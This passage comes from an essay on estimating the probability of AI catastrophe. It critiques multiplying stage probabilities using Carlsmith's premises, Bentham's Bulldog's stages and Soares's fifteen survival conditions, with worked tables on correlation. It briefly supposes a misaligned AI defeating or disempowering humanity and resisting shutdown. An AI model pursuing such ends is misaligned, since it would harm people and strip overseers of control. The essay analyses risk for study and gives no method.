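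Harms also named routes to catastrophe outside the five stages, such as people misusing an obedient AI or gradually losing influence to AI competitors. The 2.6% estimate covers only misalignment. Bentham's Bulldog separately put the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%.

Harms applied the same method to survival instead of catastrophe to show what is wrong with giving each stage a reasonable-sounding number. Humanity has to survive superintelligent AI each year for a hundred years, starting in 2026. A forecaster who knows little about 2093 might think a 99% chance of survival is sensible for that year, and for every other year. Multiplying those estimates gives a 37% chance of surviving all hundred years, and so a 63% chance of doom.

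The arithmetic is right, but it treats each year as an independent risk of the same size. Suppose instead that there is a 90% chance that the AI is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, with a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity each year. The chance of surviving the first year is still 99%, but the chance of doom within the century is only 10%. Survival until 2093 would be strong evidence that the AI is harmless, and would lower the risk for that year to about one in 100,000.

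### Fifteen conditions for survival

Soares, writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, listed 15 conditions for survival, some with further conditions attached. They fall into three groups:

- The state of the world has to allow a solution. For example, there has to be a way of using early AGI that prevents disaster, and a leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out.
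- Researchers have to solve the technical problem. They have to foresee every lethal difficulty early enough, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.
- The organisation that builds the AGI has to function well. It has to tell real solutions from fake ones under pressure, notice warning signs, and avoid leaks and splits.

Soares did not give each condition a probability. If the conditions were independent and each had an 86% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 10%, in line with his estimate that ruin is more than 90% likely.

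He raised the objection that he might be committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, after warning others about it. He agreed that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, so survival is more likely than the product suggests. He wrote that however many problems he listed, his estimate of the chance of survival could not fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. But he judged that competence to be low, citing the US government's response to COVID-19.

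If one judgement about competence matters so much, does the list of conditions add anything? Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to have a 98% chance of meeting each condition, and a 90% chance that it has only a 50% chance of meeting each one. Suppose also that the conditions are independent once we know which of these two cases is true.

| Number of conditions | Chance of meeting them all | Product of the separate chances |
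|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 5 | 12% | 5% |
| 15 | 7.4% | 0.01% |
| 30 | 5.5% | practically zero |

The first few conditions greatly lower the chance of survival, because an incompetent humanity would have to be lucky several times in a row. By the fifth condition, most of the remaining chance comes from the possibility that humanity is competent, so ten more conditions lower the total by less than five percentage points.

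The table also shows that Soares's minimum is not strict, because the total eventually falls below the 10% chance of competence. If a competent humanity met each condition only 90% of the time, its chance of meeting all 15 would be 21%, and the overall chance would be 2.1%. The length of the list therefore matters if even competent people would often fail. If they would rarely fail, the overall chance depends mainly on how likely humanity is to become competent about AI.

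The conditions may not all be necessary either. Soares acknowledged that a good enough technical solution might make up for poor teamwork or weak international coordination. In the example that gives each condition an 86% chance of being met, the chance of survival would rise from 10% to 65% if humanity could survive the failure of any two conditions.

One reader, titotal, objected that the list leaves out the possibility that a misaligned AI would be unable to defeat humanity. If the chance of that were 20%, as Bentham's Bulldog supposes, a 10% chance of meeting every condition would become a 28% chance of survival. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, replied that human reasoning is easy to surpass. He gave the example of the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which overtook some 2,500 years of human study after about three days of playing against itself. That may be a reason to put the chance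 of human victory well below 20%, but the estimate should still include it.

### The same outcome in two lists

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives Carlsmith's model of catastrophe as an example of a conjunctive model and Soares's as a disjunctive one, and notes that real disasters can combine both. A reader of Harms's reply argued that the case for doom needs many things to be true, while the case for survival needs only one.

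This reasoning is too hasty, because a single item on either list can contain several steps or several alternatives. Bentham's Bulldog counts shutting down a dangerous AI as one escape route, but it takes several steps. Carlsmith counts his fourth premise as one hurdle, but any developer's systems could contribute to the damage it describes. If 50 developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that did such damage, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would. Eli Lifland, one of the reviewers, argued that listing the steps to catastrophe makes people underestimate this problem of many actors. They might give the same premise a higher probability if they were asked instead what would make the world safe from every developer.

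Small changes to the probabilities also have large effects on either kind of list. The table shows the effect of making every stage ten percentage points less or more likely, except Carlsmith's last premise and Bentham's Bulldog's first stage, which stay at 95% and 90%.

| Estimate | Stages 10 points less likely | As given | Stages 10 points more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, from Carlsmith's premises | 1.8% | 5.1% | 12% |
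| Catastrophe, from Bentham's Bulldog's stages | 0.8% | 2.6% | 6.5% |
| Survival, from 15 conditions at 86% each | 1.6% | 10% | 54% |

Ten percentage points is a small difference compared with the disagreements among Carlsmith's reviewers. It matters most for the list of 15 conditions because the list is long and its probabilities are high. Raising each probability from 86% to 96% cuts each condition's chance of failing from 14% to 4%.

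A shared factor has opposite effects on the two kinds of estimate. Suppose one forecaster lists six steps to catastrophe at 60% each, and another lists 15 conditions for survival at 86% each. Both multiply the probabilities as if the items were independent. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if each probability is right but the items are not independent.

| How the items on each list are related | Six steps to catastrophe | 15 conditions for survival |
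|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.7% | 90% |
| Even chance that a shared factor makes every item 10 points likelier or 10 points less likely | 6.7% | 72% |
| All hold or fail together | 60% | 14% |

In the bottom row, the forecaster who seemed optimistic gets the higher chance of catastrophe. Real cases should be much less extreme, but any positive dependence that the forecasters overlooked raises the low estimate and lowers the high one. If their numbers were already conditional, they would need no correction.
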